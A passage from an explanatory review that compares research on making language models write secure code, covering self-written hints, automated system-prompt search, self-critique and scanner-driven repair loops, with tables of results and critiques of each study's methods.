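Across the three sets, the share of programs with the target weakness fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-4o, whose rate fell by 12.4 points on both SecCodePLT and SecurityEval and by 8.4 points on CyberSecEval. The other seven models' rates fell by about 0.6 points on average, but GPT-3.5's rate on SecurityEval rose from 12.4% to 22.3%.

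The hints sometimes reduced the target weakness without making programs safer overall. On SecurityEval, the share of programs with any weakness rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. (Yan and colleagues give 9.4, which is the sum for the eight models.) On CyberSecEval, it rose by 1.1 points.

#### Relevance, preciseness and directiveness

To explain the differences between models, Yan and colleagues examined the quality of the hints. A list is relevant if it names the task's target weakness. A relevant hint is precise if it also describes that weakness correctly. A directive hint explains how the weakness could arise in this particular task and what to do about it.

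One of their tasks is to parse XML, and the weakness to avoid is improper input validation (CWE-20). A list that warns only about large files using too much memory is irrelevant. A hint that names CWE-20 but describes a missing permission check is relevant but imprecise. A precise hint tells the model to validate the XML and use safe parser settings.

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the hints were relevant and precise, after checking its judgments against those of human reviewers. When the hints were both, the share of programs with the target weakness fell by 9.6 percentage points more than when they were irrelevant. Irrelevant hints sometimes increased that share. On the SecurityEval tasks where GPT-3.5's list missed the target weakness, it rose from 4.3% to 22.9%.

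The 9.6-point difference probably overstates the value of a good hint. On CyberSecEval, Llama 3.2 produced relevant and precise hints for only four tasks, and its rate of flaws on those fell from 75% to 25%, but that result counts as much in the average as GPT-4o's result on 170 tasks. Without it, the average reduction from good hints on CyberSecEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.7. The tasks that received good hints also differed from those that received irrelevant ones. On SecurityEval, they had a higher rate of flaws to begin with (about 32% on average, against 18% for those with irrelevant hints), so they had more room to improve.

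Yan and colleagues tested directiveness more fairly in a controlled experiment. They gave every model the correct CWE for each task, either as just its number and official name or as a directive hint written by GPT-4o.

| Change in programs with the target weakness (percentage points) | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own five hints, average | −2.8 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
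| Correct CWE name, average | −3.7 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| Directive hint, average | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.2 |
| Model's own five hints, GPT-4o | −12.4 | −12.4 | −8.4 |
| Correct CWE name, GPT-4o | −13.8 | −15.7 | −7.8 |
| Directive hint, GPT-4o | −13.9 | −17.3 | −9.3 |

The results for GPT-4o are a good answer to He and colleagues' objection. The model did almost as well with its own lists as when it was told the correct weakness, so a developer would have gained little by knowing the weakness in advance. The other models depended more on outside help, especially in the SecurityEval tests. The SusVibes results suggest that even a correct hint may not be enough in larger projects.

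The table gives less support to the idea that providing a remedy matters more than naming the weakness. On SecCodePLT and SecurityEval, the name alone achieved most of the average reduction, and on CyberSecEval the directive hints did slightly worse. But the directive hints may not have contained much of a remedy. Yan and colleagues' printed example, for a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, explains at length how an infinite loop could arise, but not what to write instead. A hint like the third one for the image route might work better.

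Naming one weakness in the prompt also does not prevent the others. The CyberSecEval tasks tend to make several weaknesses likely at once, and the share of programs with at least one weakness hardly changed with either kind of hint.

#### Which weaknesses respond

Yan and colleagues conclude that good hints work best for weaknesses with a local fix, such as command injection, cross-site scripting and code injection. They think path traversal, unsafe XML processing and access control are harder because a fix may involve several functions or configuration settings.

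Their figures only partly support this. On SecCodePLT, with relevant and precise hints, an average of about 2% of programs still had the target weakness on command injection tasks, compared with about 5% on path traversal tasks. But the rate was also 5% to 6% for cross-site scripting and code injection, no better than for the supposedly harder types. GPT-4o's programs on the same benchmark had none of the target weaknesses when its hints were relevant and precise, so a model's ability to use a hint may matter at least as much as the type of weakness. Even with good hints, however, 6.6% of GPT-4o's programs on SecurityEval and 10.6% on CyberSecEval still had the target weakness.

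Yan and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked. They then had the models use CodeQL's findings to repair the remaining flaws.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

SecureForge, the Stanford system for improving system prompts, looks for the kinds of task in which a particular model tends to write insecure code. It uses those failures to write one system prompt for all tasks, so it doesn't have to predict the weakness for each one. Although the prompt is generic, its contents come from specific weaknesses.

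*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage pipeline. The first stage finds ordinary requests that lead to flawed code. A language model turns MITRE's code examples for 25 common weaknesses into realistic programming tasks and removes any mention of vulnerabilities. The model under test then writes code for each task, and the system keeps the tasks whose code triggers a Semgrep alert.

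The second stage turns these tasks into a larger and more varied collection. A language model rewrites a task as a different one that calls for the same libraries and skills. The model under test attempts the new task several times, which gives an estimate of how often it fails. The system then decides whether to move to the new task or stay with the old one:

probability of moving = min(1, p_new / p_old)

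Here p is the estimated share of programs with an alert. If the old task fails 40% of the time and the new one 60%, the system always moves to the new one. If the new one fails 20% of the time, it moves with probability one half. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from distributions too complicated to calculate directly. Each rewrite starts from the current task rather than the original, so the tasks gradually become more varied while still tending to cause failures. In a comparison, this method was up to twice as successful at finding new failing tasks as repeatedly rewriting the original.

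The third stage improves the system prompt with GEPA, an existing optimizer. The model under test writes code using the current prompt, and each program scores +1 or −1 based on Semgrep's results. GPT-5.4 reads the failed programs, along with the CWE and line number of each alert, and proposes changes to the prompt. GEPA keeps the most successful versions and repeats the process.

#### Comparison with simpler prompts

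Einstein and colleagues compared the result with a plain request, a "secure" prompt and a "CWE-aware" prompt on 250 tasks that the optimizer had not seen. Even when asked for secure code, leading models wrote programs with alerts 23% of the time, and 12.7% of programs had an alert but still passed their unit tests. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary requests, because the pipeline is designed to find tasks that go wrong.

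SecureForge's prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48%, while the share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed. The combined rate rose by a statistically significant amount for the leading models. It also rose by up to 13.5% on 203 tasks adapted from real sessions with coding agents. SecureForge's use of functional tests is an important advantage over the evidence for MA-CoT and self-written hints, which doesn't include any.

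The comparison with the CWE-aware prompt is less convincing. Einstein and colleagues say this prompt gives the model information about the CWE under test, but the version they print names no weakness. It asks for production code and adds, "We will be evaluating the code on CWE static analysis". The printed "secure" prompt is weaker still. It asks for production code with debugging output disabled and never uses the word "secure". If these are the prompts they ran, SecureForge has beaten two generic prompts, and nobody has yet compared it with a hint that names the right weakness and its remedy.

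Semgrep both guided the search and graded the final programs, so some of the improvement may consist of avoiding patterns that Semgrep recognizes. The functional tests were fairly light. A language model wrote them, with instructions to include at least two or three cases, and the researchers checked 50 by hand.

A prompt optimized for one model may not work for another, so each model needs its own search. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost of a search at $150, but multiplying the number of tokens they report by the token price they give yields $750. Either amount is small for a company that will use the prompt thousands of times. So far, Einstein and colleagues have tested the method only on new Python code written in a single reply.

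SecureForge reduced every type of weakness in the test except code injection (CWE-94) and missing authentication (CWE-306). Missing authentication is also the weakness that remains in the image route after the path traversal fix. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file may not show. A system prompt can include a reminder to check who is making a request, but it can't specify which users should be allowed to delete an image.

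## The case for having the model review and rewrite its own code

In self-critique, the model writes the program first and then looks for flaws in it. People who favour this approach think that spotting a flaw in finished code is easier than avoiding it while also trying to make the program work. The developer doesn't need a scanner and doesn't have to anticipate the weakness before any code exists, as a hint requires.

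The early evidence was encouraging. In the Python comparison by Tony and colleagues, self-critique was the most effective technique for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their results for C suggested the same. The OpenSSF guide (2025) includes two self-critique prompts that developers can copy.

People also tend to skip the review themselves. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers working with coding assistants, describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One of them asked the assistant whether there were any other security concerns, and it raised denial-of-service attacks, which the participant had not thought of. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that contained flaws. An automatic review step would at least prompt the model to look for security problems every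 time.

### One round of each method

Most self-critique experiments build on one of three methods that researchers published in 2023 for general tasks, not for security.

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). After the model answers, it receives the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," followed by "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." OpenSSF's guide contains the same two prompts.

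A good critique of the image route would mention that the file name comes from the request and could contain `../`. But the prompt doesn't mention security, so the model might instead report that the route crashes when the file doesn't exist. Its rewrite would then handle missing files but still delete `../app.db`. Bruni and colleagues adapted the method by asking explicitly for a security review and then a rewrite based on it.

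Self-Refine, from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, also alternates between feedback and rewriting. Its prompts include examples of good feedback, which identifies a particular part of the output and says how to change it. The model also sees its whole history:

next draft = M(instructions, task, y₀, f₀, y₁, f₁, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the model, y₀ is the first draft, f₀ is the feedback on it, and so on. The history is meant to stop the model from repeating its mistakes, but it makes each prompt longer. By the fourth rewrite, the prompt contains four drafts and four sets of feedback.

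*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an evaluator. For programming tasks, the model writes up to six unit tests and the system runs them. If a test fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong that it can use in its next attempt.

| Method | What the model sees when it rewrites | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | The latest draft and the critique of it | After a set number of rounds, or on a rule of thumb or outside feedback |
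| Self-Refine | Every earlier draft and all the feedback | When the feedback signals that the work is done, or after four rounds |
| Reflexion | The latest attempt, its test results and a stored reflection | When the evaluator accepts the result |

Running tests gives the model information it could not get by rereading its code, so Reflexion is not pure self-critique, even when the model writes the tests.

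### What happened without outside feedback

The original experiments show how much these methods depend on knowing whether an answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested RCI on arithmetic and common-sense questions and ended the loop as soon as the model's answer was correct, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Without access to the correct answers, RCI matched the plain prompt on half of the benchmarks and did worse on the rest.

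Self-Refine barely improved ChatGPT's mathematics score, which rose from 74.8% to 75.0%. About a quarter of the model's first answers were wrong, yet its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than 5%.

The method did better at speeding up programs, where almost any draft can be improved. ChatGPT optimized 23.9% of programs on its first attempt and 24.8% when it rewrote them without feedback. Generic feedback raised this to 26.0% and specific feedback to 27.5%, so the content of the feedback mattered more than the extra attempt.

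Shinn and colleagues removed parts of Reflexion one at a time on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, the model solved only 52%, because it could not tell which programs already worked, and it made harmful changes to them.

These models are old, but the same problem is harder in security. The insecure image route passes every ordinary test of whether it deletes images, so a model that writes only functional tests would not find the flaw.

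### Reflexion with a scanner's help

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) ran the largest test of the idea in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*. They gave five open models 1,404 tasks in eight languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Rust. Each model wrote a program for every task and then revised it three times. They checked the code's security with the Insecure Code Detector (ICD), a static analyzer that comes with the CyberSecEval benchmark. They also counted incomplete programs and replies that were not purely code as insecure.

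| Programs judged secure | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 72.9% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 84.5% |
| Codestral-22B | 71.9% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 71.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 69.6% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Average | 70.7% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

The average gain was 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Datta and colleagues therefore recommend one round by default and further rounds only for programs that are still insecure. In later rounds, some models also introduced new alerts in 1% to 2% of programs.

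In the study by Datta and colleagues, each prompt listed the weaknesses that ICD had flagged in earlier drafts, with short hints, so the models did not have to find the flaws themselves. The prompt also asked for only code, so the model never wrote down a critique. Datta and colleagues present the results as evidence that models can improve their own code through reflection, but in practice this was a repair loop in which ICD was used both to guide the repairs and to grade them. The study did not test whether the programs worked.

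### Five assistants build a login system

In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had models review their own code without a scanner's findings. They asked five coding assistants to build a small Flask application with registration, login and dashboard pages. The assistants were Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Cursor, OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.3, GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

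Each assistant worked from four prompts. The basic prompt didn't mention security, and the second added only the word "secure". The third also included a long list of requirements from the password and login guidelines of NIST, the US standards institute. In the fourth, which Singh and colleagues call reprompting, the model reviewed code it had already written against the same list. It had to mark each requirement as complete, partly complete or incomplete, then add what was missing.

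Singh and colleagues inspected the code by hand and attacked the running applications, for example by guessing passwords repeatedly and reusing stolen session cookies. The table lists some of the protections they looked for and how many of the five assistants included each one.

| Protection | Basic | "Secure" | NIST list | Review against the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries safe from injection | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
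| Account lockout after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Logout after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Protection against forged requests | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Content security policy header | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The applications generated from the basic and "secure" prompts lacked most of these defences, and the review produced the most complete applications overall. Singh and colleagues conclude that a single prompt is not enough and that this kind of self-audit is required.

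Their results support a narrower conclusion. The NIST list includes limits on failed logins and inactivity timeouts, and the review filled the remaining gaps in both. The list does not include protection against forged requests (where another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request) or security headers. Some assistants added these protections anyway when they wrote code from the list, but no assistant added a missing one during the review.

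The review therefore checked the code against known requirements, which makes it closer to a detailed hint than to unaided self-critique. Singh and colleagues did not test a review without the list, so the experiment can't show what the models would have noticed by themselves. The experiment was also small, with one result for each of the 20 combinations of assistant and prompt.

### Noticing a flaw and repairing it

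A model can't deliberately fix a flaw that it doesn't detect. If models often miss their own mistakes, self-critique will often fail, even if they are good at fixing code.

In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately. Four open models each wrote C programs for the same 89 simple tasks. Infer, a static analyzer from Meta, found 44 problems in the programs, mostly memory errors such as using a null pointer. The researchers checked these by hand and judged 5 to be false alarms.

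Each model then reviewed all the programs, including those by the other models. For each program, the prompt named and described a particular type of flaw, and the model had to say whether it was present. This should be easier than an open-ended review. In a separate test, the models received Infer's report and had up to six attempts to repair each program.

| Model | Flaws noticed (of 25) | Alerts removed when given the report |
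|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 23 | 24 of 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 29 of 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 39 of 44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14 | 39 of 44 |

(The first column has a lower total because it leaves out the false alarms and counts repeated flaws of one type in a program once. Gemma's repair total is lower because some of its rewrites did not compile.)

Gemma detected 23 flaws only because it answered "yes" to most questions, and no more than 5% of its warnings about any model's code were correct. The contrast between detecting flaws and fixing them is clearest in Llama 3 70B, which detected a fifth of the flaws when asked about them but removed 89% of the alerts when told where the flaws were.

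Using a different model as reviewer would not have solved the problem. Llama 3 70B noticed 1 of the 6 flaws in its own programs and 4 of the 19 in other models' programs. These samples are tiny, but they show no sign that the model was much worse at finding its own mistakes.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The study mostly used Infer to judge the repairs. The researchers manually checked the 39 alerts that remained after the repairs and found that only one was a real flaw. They did not report a similar check of the alerts that had disappeared.

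#### Newer models on code from real conversations

Newer models detect many more vulnerabilities. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) ran four scanners on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared. They examined 114 of the flagged files by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities, of which ChatGPT had written 31 and the users 25.

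In September 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to find and fix the security issues in each file. The prompt told the model to act as a senior developer with security expertise, but did not say which flaws to look for. The table below sorts their results by whether the model had noticed each flaw.

| Model | Flaws noticed (of 56) | Noticed and fixed | Not noticed but fixed anyway |
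|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 43 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 41 | 2 |

Across the three models, there were 168 chances to notice a flaw. The models noticed 135 (80%) and fixed 125 of those (93%). Of the 33 they missed, the rewrite happened to remove 4 (12%). The overall share of flaws fixed is therefore:

0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.12 ≈ 0.77

If the models had repaired every flaw they detected, the total would have risen to only 83%. If they had detected every flaw and repaired them at the same rate as before, it would have reached 93%. The 93% figure is optimistic because the flaws they missed may be harder to fix. Even so, failure to detect flaws was the main limit on these models, as it was for Llama 3 70B.

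Path traversal appeared three times in the sample. All three models found and fixed one case and missed the other two, which three of the scanners had flagged. Both missed flaws were on line 78 of their files, so they may come from versions of the same program.

The study also shows that detection improved quickly. In October 2024, GPT-4o detected 18 of 32 flaws (56%) in an earlier part of the collection. Newer models detected 75% to 82% of the flaws confirmed in that part a year later. Belozerov and colleagues point out that their preprint had been public in the meantime and could have influenced the newer models' training. The 2025 models now have successors, so current detection rates may be higher.

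The 80% figure has two limitations as a measure of self-critique. The models reviewed code written by users and older versions of GPT, not their own. The study also counted only flaws that a scanner had already found, so it can't show how often models notice flaws that scanners miss.

It also gives no overall rate of false alarms, although there clearly were some. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four types of weakness in a file that contained a single harmless line, which writes a fixed message to the error log. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an article about the study, compares such a model to an alarm that catches real smoke but also rings when there is no fire. In self-critique, the model then rewrites the code in response to these alarms.

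### When a review is worth its tokens

Even one round of RCI takes three replies from the model instead of one. The extra replies are most likely to be worthwhile when the original request didn't mention security and the model is good at recognizing flaws. The review then prompts the model to check for flaws that it can recognize but wasn't asked to look for. A model like Llama 3 70B would use just as many tokens and miss most of the flaws.

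The login experiment suggests that a checklist makes the review more useful, but it has to cover the relevant risks. For the image route, the checklist could include where each file path comes from and who is allowed to delete an image. A model that reads the whole route could notice that the login check is missing, which scanners tend to overlook, although none of these experiments measured how often models notice it.

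Further rounds with the same prompt are harder to justify because the model sees new code but gets no new information about what is wrong with it. Even in Datta and colleagues' study, where a scanner supplied new findings each round, more than two thirds of the total gain came in the first round. Without scanner findings, a model that has overlooked a flaw once may approve the code again.

Self-critique is also easy to mistake for an outside check. OpenSSF's sample instructions tell the model to "run or simulate" tools such as CodeQL and Bandit and to revise the code until it "passes all simulated scans". If the model only simulates the scan, no analyzer has examined the code, and a clean result is only the model's own assessment.

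## The case for feeding scanner findings back to the model

The main weakness of self-critique is that models overlook flaws they could have fixed. In the test by Dolcetti and colleagues, Llama 3 70B missed most of the flaws but removed most of the alerts once it had an analyzer's report. In a repair loop, a scanner can supply the knowledge the model lacks, and its alerts also give the line where the code needs to change.

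An alert can help even when the model already knows about the problem. *SecReason* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) describes a task in which the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, the model listed `#` and `?` as characters that make a prefix invalid. Its draft code checked only for slashes and empty prefixes, yet the model judged the check sufficient when it reviewed the draft. In a web address, `#` ends the name of the server, so a user who entered `evil.com#` could send the request to `evil.com` instead of the trusted domain. The model repaired the check after a scanner flagged it.

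### One successful round

A basic repair loop looks like this:

```
code = model.write(task)
alerts = scan(code)
round = 0
while alerts and round < limit:
    feedback = format(alerts)
    code = model.repair(task, code, feedback)
    alerts = scan(code)
    round = round + 1
return code
```

Yan and colleagues ran CodeQL on a program for almost the same task as the image route. With the line numbers changed to fit the image route, the alert would read:

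```
CWE-22, line 10, column 15: Accessing paths influenced by users can
allow an attacker to access unexpected resources.
```

Line 10 is the call to `os.remove`, and the path begins at column 15. The model receives the original task, the route it wrote, this alert and an instruction to fix the problem. In a successful round, it adds code that resolves the full path and checks that the result is inside the image folder. The analyzer then scans the new version. If it recognizes the check as a safeguard, it raises no alert and the loop returns the corrected route.

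Nobody had to predict path traversal in advance, as a hint would have required, but the login check is still missing.

### How much the alert adds

A second attempt can improve a program even if the model gets no new information, so the value of an alert is how much better the repairs are with it than without it. Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, made this comparison with Copilot Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They selected 90 Python and JavaScript files that Copilot had written for public projects. The files contained 295 weaknesses.

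Copilot Chat's built-in `/fix` command removed 19.3% of the weaknesses. A prompt that asked it to check the code for a security weakness and fix any it found removed 31.8%. When the prompt included the scanners' warnings, the figure rose to 55.5%. The warnings came from CodeQL, with Bandit for Python and ESLint for JavaScript, and the same tools checked the repaired code.

| Weakness | Present | Fixed without warnings | Fixed with warnings |
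|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers (CWE-330) | 55 | 13 | 54 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 30 | 16 | 21 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 13 | 0 | 0 |

About 60% of the additional fixes were for predictable random numbers. Replacing the source of random numbers is easy, but a model is unlikely to do it unless the problem is pointed out. The warnings barely helped with injection or path traversal, where fixing the code takes much more than finding the vulnerable line.

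Surikov's just-in-time pipeline, published in August 2026, allows a similar comparison using newer models. Each of four Claude models wrote programs for 26 tasks, and the same model then reviewed them in a separate role. The pipeline supplemented each finding with related techniques from ATT&CK (MITRE's catalogue of how attackers operate), real vulnerabilities of the same type, and advice on safe Python. The model then had one chance to repair its program. A second version of the pipeline also gave the model the alerts from CodeQL and Bandit.

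CodeQL and Bandit graded the programs in both versions, and in the second their findings also guided the model. The table gives the average number of scanner findings per program over ten runs.

| Model | First draft | Repair after the model's review | Repair after the review and scanner alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
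| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Average | 1.34 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Findings fell by 42% without the scanner alerts and by 57% with them, so roughly three quarters of the improvement came from the review and the added background information. The alerts helped every model, Haiku most and Sonnet 5 hardly at all. They also narrowed the gap between the four models. Haiku's first drafts had two and a half times as many findings as Opus's, but after the full repair the two had almost the same number. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked.

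### Raw and explained alerts

The CodeQL alert for the image route gives the location of the flaw but not a remedy. Yan and colleagues tested whether an explanation would help. Eight models each had one chance to repair their programs, using either the raw CodeQL alert, GPT-4o's explanation of why the code was unsafe and what to change, or the model's own explanation of the alert. The researchers used CodeQL both to guide the repairs and to grade them.

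In one of their examples, the task was to extract the files in a TAR archive to the `/tmp` folder. Given the raw alert, a model normalized the file paths and removed leading slashes, which still allowed `../` to lead out of the folder. Given an explanation, it checked that each path stayed inside the folder before extracting the file.

GPT-4o's explanations were not always this useful. For the image-deletion task, it first suggested checking that the path contained no sequences such as `../`, which would not stop an absolute path. It mentioned restricting the operation to one directory only after that.

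The table shows how the share of programs with each task's target weakness changed after one round of repair.

| Change in percentage points | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw alert, average | −1.7 | −4.7 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o's explanation, average | −2.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Model's own explanation, average | −1.6 | −2.0 | −4.9 |
| Raw alert, GPT-4o | −5.3 | −14.3 | −9.0 |
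| GPT-4o's explanation, GPT-4o | −7.3 | −15.7 | −8.7 |

When GPT-4o received scanner alerts along with its own explanations of them, its vulnerability rate fell from 15.0% to 7.7% on SecCodePLT, from 25.6% to 9.9% on SecurityEval and from 17.1% to 8.4% on CyberSecEval. Most of this improvement came from the alerts. The explanations added only one or two percentage points to the reduction on the first two benchmarks, and on the third the alerts alone worked slightly better.

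On average, the raw alert also did better on CyberSecEval, mainly because explanations hurt the results of some open models. StarCoder2's reduction fell from 10.9 points with the raw alert to 4.0 with explanations. Yan and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to act on long explanations that cover several weaknesses. But they checked the quality of the explanations only on the other two benchmarks, so poor explanations could also be the cause.

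Asking a weak model to explain a scanner alert to itself before repairing its code can make the code less secure. On SecurityEval, 24.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's original programs had the target weakness, compared with 27.1% after repairs based on its own explanations. For a model of this kind, giving it the raw alert was safer than having it write an explanation.

On average, raw alerts helped less on SecCodePLT than the hints that the same models wrote for themselves before coding, but much more on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4o gained more from its hints than from explained alerts on SecCodePLT, and almost as much on CyberSecEval, so the alerts were more useful to models that could not predict their own mistakes. The comparison is slightly unfair to the hints, because CodeQL graded both methods but guided only the repairs.

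### One proposed fix or several

The usual fix for a weakness may not suit the task. Suppose a function counts the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies, and Bandit flags the query as a possible SQL injection. The standard fix is to put a placeholder in the query and pass the outside value separately, but a placeholder can stand only for a value such as a number or text, not for a table name.

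In a repair printed in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a query with a placeholder where the table's name should be. The database would reject this query every time, but Blyth and colleagues count the alert as resolved.

Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP), an early repair loop, has the model propose several fixes before it changes the code. Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues introduced it in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023) and tested it on the same row-counting problem. GPT-4 proposed using placeholders, allowing only approved table names, or using a library that builds the queries. In the second proposal, it correctly noted that placeholders don't work for table names. FDSP tries the proposals in turn, with several attempts at each, and stops as soon as Bandit reports no issues.

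PythonSecurityEval, a benchmark built to test FDSP, contains 470 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. The table shows the share of GPT-4's programs that each analyzer flagged.

| Method | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Model asked to find and fix any security issue | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Raw Bandit report | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Explained Bandit report | 8.7% | 8.5% |
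| FDSP | 7.4% | 7.7% |

The last three methods used Bandit's findings to guide repairs, and Bandit was also used to grade the results. Measured with Bandit, giving GPT-4 the raw report was 16 percentage points better than asking it to look for security issues. The difference was half a point when measured with CodeQL, which was not used in the repairs.

Having several proposals helped weaker models most. Compared with the explained report, FDSP lowered the share of programs with Bandit alerts by 1.3 percentage points for GPT-4, 7.9 for GPT-3.5 and 10.8 for CodeLlama. GPT-4 benefited only when it had both the extra proposals and the extra attempts. When Alrashedy and colleagues allowed it only one proposal, Bandit flagged 10.0% of the programs, and with only one attempt, Bandit flagged 9.5%. Both rates are slightly higher than with the raw report.

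Proposing more fixes cannot help if the model fails to apply them. Alrashedy and colleagues examined seven programs that FDSP had not fixed and found that GPT-4 had proposed a valid solution for each but had not applied it properly. They did not test whether the repaired programs worked, and they acknowledge that repairs could break a program.

### Adding other tools

Some repair loops add other tools, so that the model can also correct programs that don't run or don't do what the user asked.

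Blyth and colleagues combined Bandit with unit tests and Pylint, which checks for programming errors and poor style. They had GPT-4o repair its own programs for the PythonSecurityEval tasks in up to ten rounds. The system inserted each alert into the program next to the code it concerned, and if a program failed its tests, the next prompt included the error.

They also varied how many alerts the model received in each round. In every version, the share of programs with Bandit alerts fell from 43–45% to 13–15%, and the share that passed all their tests rose from about 37% to 47%. Bandit again supplied both the feedback for repairs and the measure of security. The rise in working programs suggests that a loop can improve security and functionality together if the model also sees the test failures. It doesn't show that the security repairs broke nothing, because the model was fixing ordinary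 bugs at the same time.

The number of alerts per round made little difference to security. Giving the model one alert at a time left 15.3% of programs flagged, compared with 13.4% for two at a time and 14.3% for all at once. One at a time was clearly worse for style problems, probably because ten rounds were too few to work through them all.

In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction of any loop described here. Their system checks short C and C++ programs with the GCC compiler, CodeQL, and KLEE, which explores many paths through a program by treating its inputs as unknowns. The model has up to three attempts to fix the problems these tools find. When a program passes every check, the system stores it and can later show it to the model as an example for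 a similar task.

| | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, before | After | CodeLlama-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a critical CodeQL alert | 36.35% | 1.45% | 58.55% | 22.19% |
| Does not compile | 39.79% | 20.43% | 49.71% | 28.72% |
| Compiles but fails KLEE's checks | 60.09% | 5.72% | 19.98% | 12.18% |

Vulnerabilities fell by 96% for DeepSeek-Coder and by 62% for CodeLlama, with CodeQL used both to guide the repairs and to evaluate them. Both models are small and several years old, and they started from a very low baseline. If the percentages refer to all programs, almost none of DeepSeek-Coder's first drafts both compiled and passed KLEE's checks, compared with about 74% of its programs after the repair loop.

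The low final rate for DeepSeek-Coder calls for some caution, because a fifth of its programs still did not compile, and Sriram and colleagues don't explain how they judged the security of those programs. They also tested only the complete system, so the results cannot show whether the improvement came from CodeQL's alerts, the other two tools, the stored examples or the extra attempts.

### When to stop and which version to keep

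Studies differ in how many rounds of repair they allow. Surikov allowed one, as did Yan and colleagues. Sriram and colleagues allowed three attempts, and Blyth and colleagues allowed ten rounds. In the ten-round experiment, many programs stopped improving after the third or fourth round. By the tenth, a further round had less than a 10% chance of improving a program, unless the model received only one alert at a time.

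If alerts remain when the loop reaches its limit, the original FDSP algorithm returns the last version, even if an earlier one had fewer alerts. Lunghi and colleagues rebuilt FDSP for their own comparison and changed it to return the version with the fewest alerts. They also discarded versions with invalid syntax. Without this rule, a syntax error could pass as a clean scan, because an analyzer reports no alerts for a program it cannot parse.

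Blyth and colleagues instead compare versions after every round, using a score:

score = −(total weight of all alerts) if the program passes every test, and −∞ otherwise

A Bandit alert has a weight of 30, 20 or 10, depending on its severity, and a Pylint alert has a weight of 3. The new version replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. If both fail their tests, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight. A version that fails its tests therefore never replaces one that passes.

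When security and style alerts count toward one score, the loop can keep a repair that adds a security alert. For example, a repair that clears four style alerts and adds one low-severity security alert improves the score by 2 points. Comparing the security alerts first, and using style only to break ties, would avoid this.

### Warning the model before it finishes

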